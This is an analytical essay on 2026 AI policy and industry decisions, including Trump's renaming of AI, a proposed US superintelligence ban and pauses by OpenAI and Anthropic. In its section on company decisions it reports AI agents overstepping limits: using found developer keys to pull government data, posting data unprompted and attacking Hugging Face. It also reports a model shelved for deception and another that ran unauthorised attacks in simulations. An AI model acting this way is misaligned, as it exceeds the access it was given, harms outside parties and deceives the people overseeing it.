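The US government usually says it supports AI to compete with China. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI experiments. The order, as reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, says America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. The mission's other stated purpose, to speed up scientific discovery, would be enough to explain it. Governments have also funded computing to beat foreign rivals without expecting superintelligence, as the Reagan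 administration did when it feared Japan.

Trump uses the same argument against regulation. His June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, attributes America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". His administration opposes regulation in many other industries, so it might have opposed AI regulation whatever China did.

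In September 2026 Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate on safety. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump then told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot" and intended to stay ahead. A large lead is an odd reason to refuse to slow down, since in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, a team with a larger lead can be more careful. Trump's conclusion makes more sense if he thinks the lead could disappear quickly, or if he sees little danger. Condon reports that he considers fears about AI overblown.

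The race argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, because AI that improves weapons and factories would be reason enough to race. But talk of superintelligence makes coming second look worse, and a government that believes the winner takes everything will be harder to persuade to slow down.

### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI. Agencies must use it in letters, press statements, websites and policy documents, but the order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

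Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. His order renaming AI cited only one consultation, a poll on his social network in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes a more political explanation from Politico, that he wanted to rebrand AI while others were calling for restraint.

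*Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate accord the same day. Political Wire links to a report that calls it a "morally binding" pact on self-regulation. Stanciuc lists the signatures of Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Huang on the pages Trump posted. A promise that is only morally binding commits a company to very little, so the signatures are weak evidence of what these executives believe.

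The new name makes the debate harder to follow, though it adds no money for data centres or model training. In federal documents, an ordinary customer-service chatbot now counts as "super intelligence". Anyone who measures superintelligence talk by counting the phrase in those documents will see a jump after September caused by the renaming rather than by any change in what officials expect from AI.

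### A bill to ban superintelligence

Less than four weeks before the renaming, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The bill proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the law and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

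The bill's summary defines superintelligence more broadly than most people do. It includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to the usual definition of AGI. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. A second part of the definition covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever else they can do.

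The sponsors say they want the ban because companies are losing control of their models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. It also quotes the companies' promises to stop if their technology became unsafe. Anthropic, for example, said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards.

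Sanders' distrust of big technology companies is the best alternative explanation. The announcement attacks "AI oligarchs", and in March he had already drafted a bill to stop data centre construction, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that he and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both oppose data centres. But the bill's findings begin with warnings of catastrophe from "leading experts and industry leaders". Sanders used these warnings, whatever the executives hoped to achieve with them, as grounds for stopping construction that their companies depend on.

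If Congress passed either bill, superintelligence talk would have helped to limit the growth of models. It has passed neither so far.

### Decisions that could cost a company something

A company's expensive decisions reveal more about its beliefs than its cheap ones do. The table lists five decisions from 2026, each with the company's stated reason and the best alternative explanation.

| Decision | Stated reason | Best alternative explanation | Likely cost to the company |
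|---|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic drops its promise not to train models without adequate safety measures | Stopping alone would not help while rivals continued | It wanted to keep up commercially | None, since it removed a restriction |
| June: Anthropic calls for a coordinated pause | AI may soon build its own successors | Publicity before its share sale | Very little unless rivals agree |
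| September: leading companies endorse a slower pace | Safety should come before growth | They wanted to avoid stricter laws | Potentially large, if they follow through |
| September: OpenAI pauses training | Its agents had gone beyond their instructions | Legal and political trouble | Lost research time |
| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Customers would not trust the model | A delayed product and some lost customers |

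Anthropic's decision in February shows how belief in powerful AI can weaken a safety rule. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company had promised never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped while its competitors pressed ahead. Someone could sincerely reach that conclusion because they expect superintelligence and distrust the other developers, or because they are worried about losing customers.

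Marina Favaro and Clark argued similarly in the June post that a pause by one company would change who was in the lead without giving society the wider deliberation it needed. They wanted several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The companies would have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expected to join such a pause, but admitted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

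Nolan notes that Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for its share sale only a week earlier. She also cites an older accusation from David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, that the company uses safety to get regulations that slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects the accusation. Its proposed pause would be expensive if others accepted it, but as long as nobody could verify a pause, the company could make the offer and keep training.

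Amodei's essay in September brought more companies into the discussion. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours. Amodei had warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman said pacing would have a cost but would be worth it, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Bloomberg, 2026).

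OpenAI also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, adds that Amodei wanted a waiver from US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. An agreement between AI companies could make AI safer, but it could also protect the companies already ahead. The timing also suggests political pressure, since Sanders and Casar had announced their ban nine days earlier.

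OpenAI took a more concrete step on 25 September, when it stopped training its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The company had disclosed that its agents behaved unexpectedly while searching government websites that summer. In one case, they found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education, which turned out to be public. In another, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being instructed to. Condon notes that OpenAI had also halted development in July, after the attack on Hugging Face.

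OpenAI spent about $170 million a week on computing for research and development in 2025. A pause could waste roughly that much each week if the chips stood idle, but much less if OpenAI used them for other experiments or to serve customers. Either way, the company gave up some time in a close race. A belief that superintelligence is near may have made the incidents seem more alarming, but agents that misbehave on government websites would be a legal concern for any company.

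Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

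Jackson predicted that some people would call the announcement a stunt to excite investors. He doubts that it was one, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. OpenAI also made the announcement the day before its developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

But the decision was a smaller setback than it sounds. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. It planned to build future versions on the shelved model's base, so the pretraining wasn't wasted, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The tests delayed a product by about a month and gave OpenAI no reason to train a smaller model.

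An agent that deceives its users is a bad product, so OpenAI had reason to hold it back even without believing in superintelligence. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. If OpenAI had mainly feared a future superintelligence, one might have expected it to withdraw that model too.

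Newport argues that belief in superintelligence makes companies more reckless. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's decision to remove restrictions from many agents and release them in a poorly isolated environment. Newport thinks the company was desperate to do well on a hacking test that it saw as a step towards superintelligence. He relies partly on conversations with people connected to the companies, and concedes that OpenAI may also have wanted an impressive score before selling shares. One of his readers suggested instead that developers have to test unsupervised agents because criminals and foreign governments will use them anyway. That is a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't excuse poor isolation.

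### Do future dangers distract from present ones?

Many critics say that attention to superintelligence distracts from the harm AI already does. Alex Cranz, in The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026), accuses the industry of a three-year branding exercise about the future of AI that neglects its present problems. In her view, executives ask politicians to regulate them while resisting protections against those problems.

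Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

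This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers can worry about only one kind of danger. But the participants didn't have to divide a budget or decide which bill to debate first. Legislatures have limited time and universities have limited money, so future dangers could still displace present ones in their decisions even if public concern stays the same. Researchers could test this by comparing how committees and research funders divided their time and money before and after prominent warnings about superintelligence.

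Some cases would be hard to sort into one category or the other. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of behaviour that people who fear superintelligence had warned about, but it was also an ordinary computer crime with a real victim.
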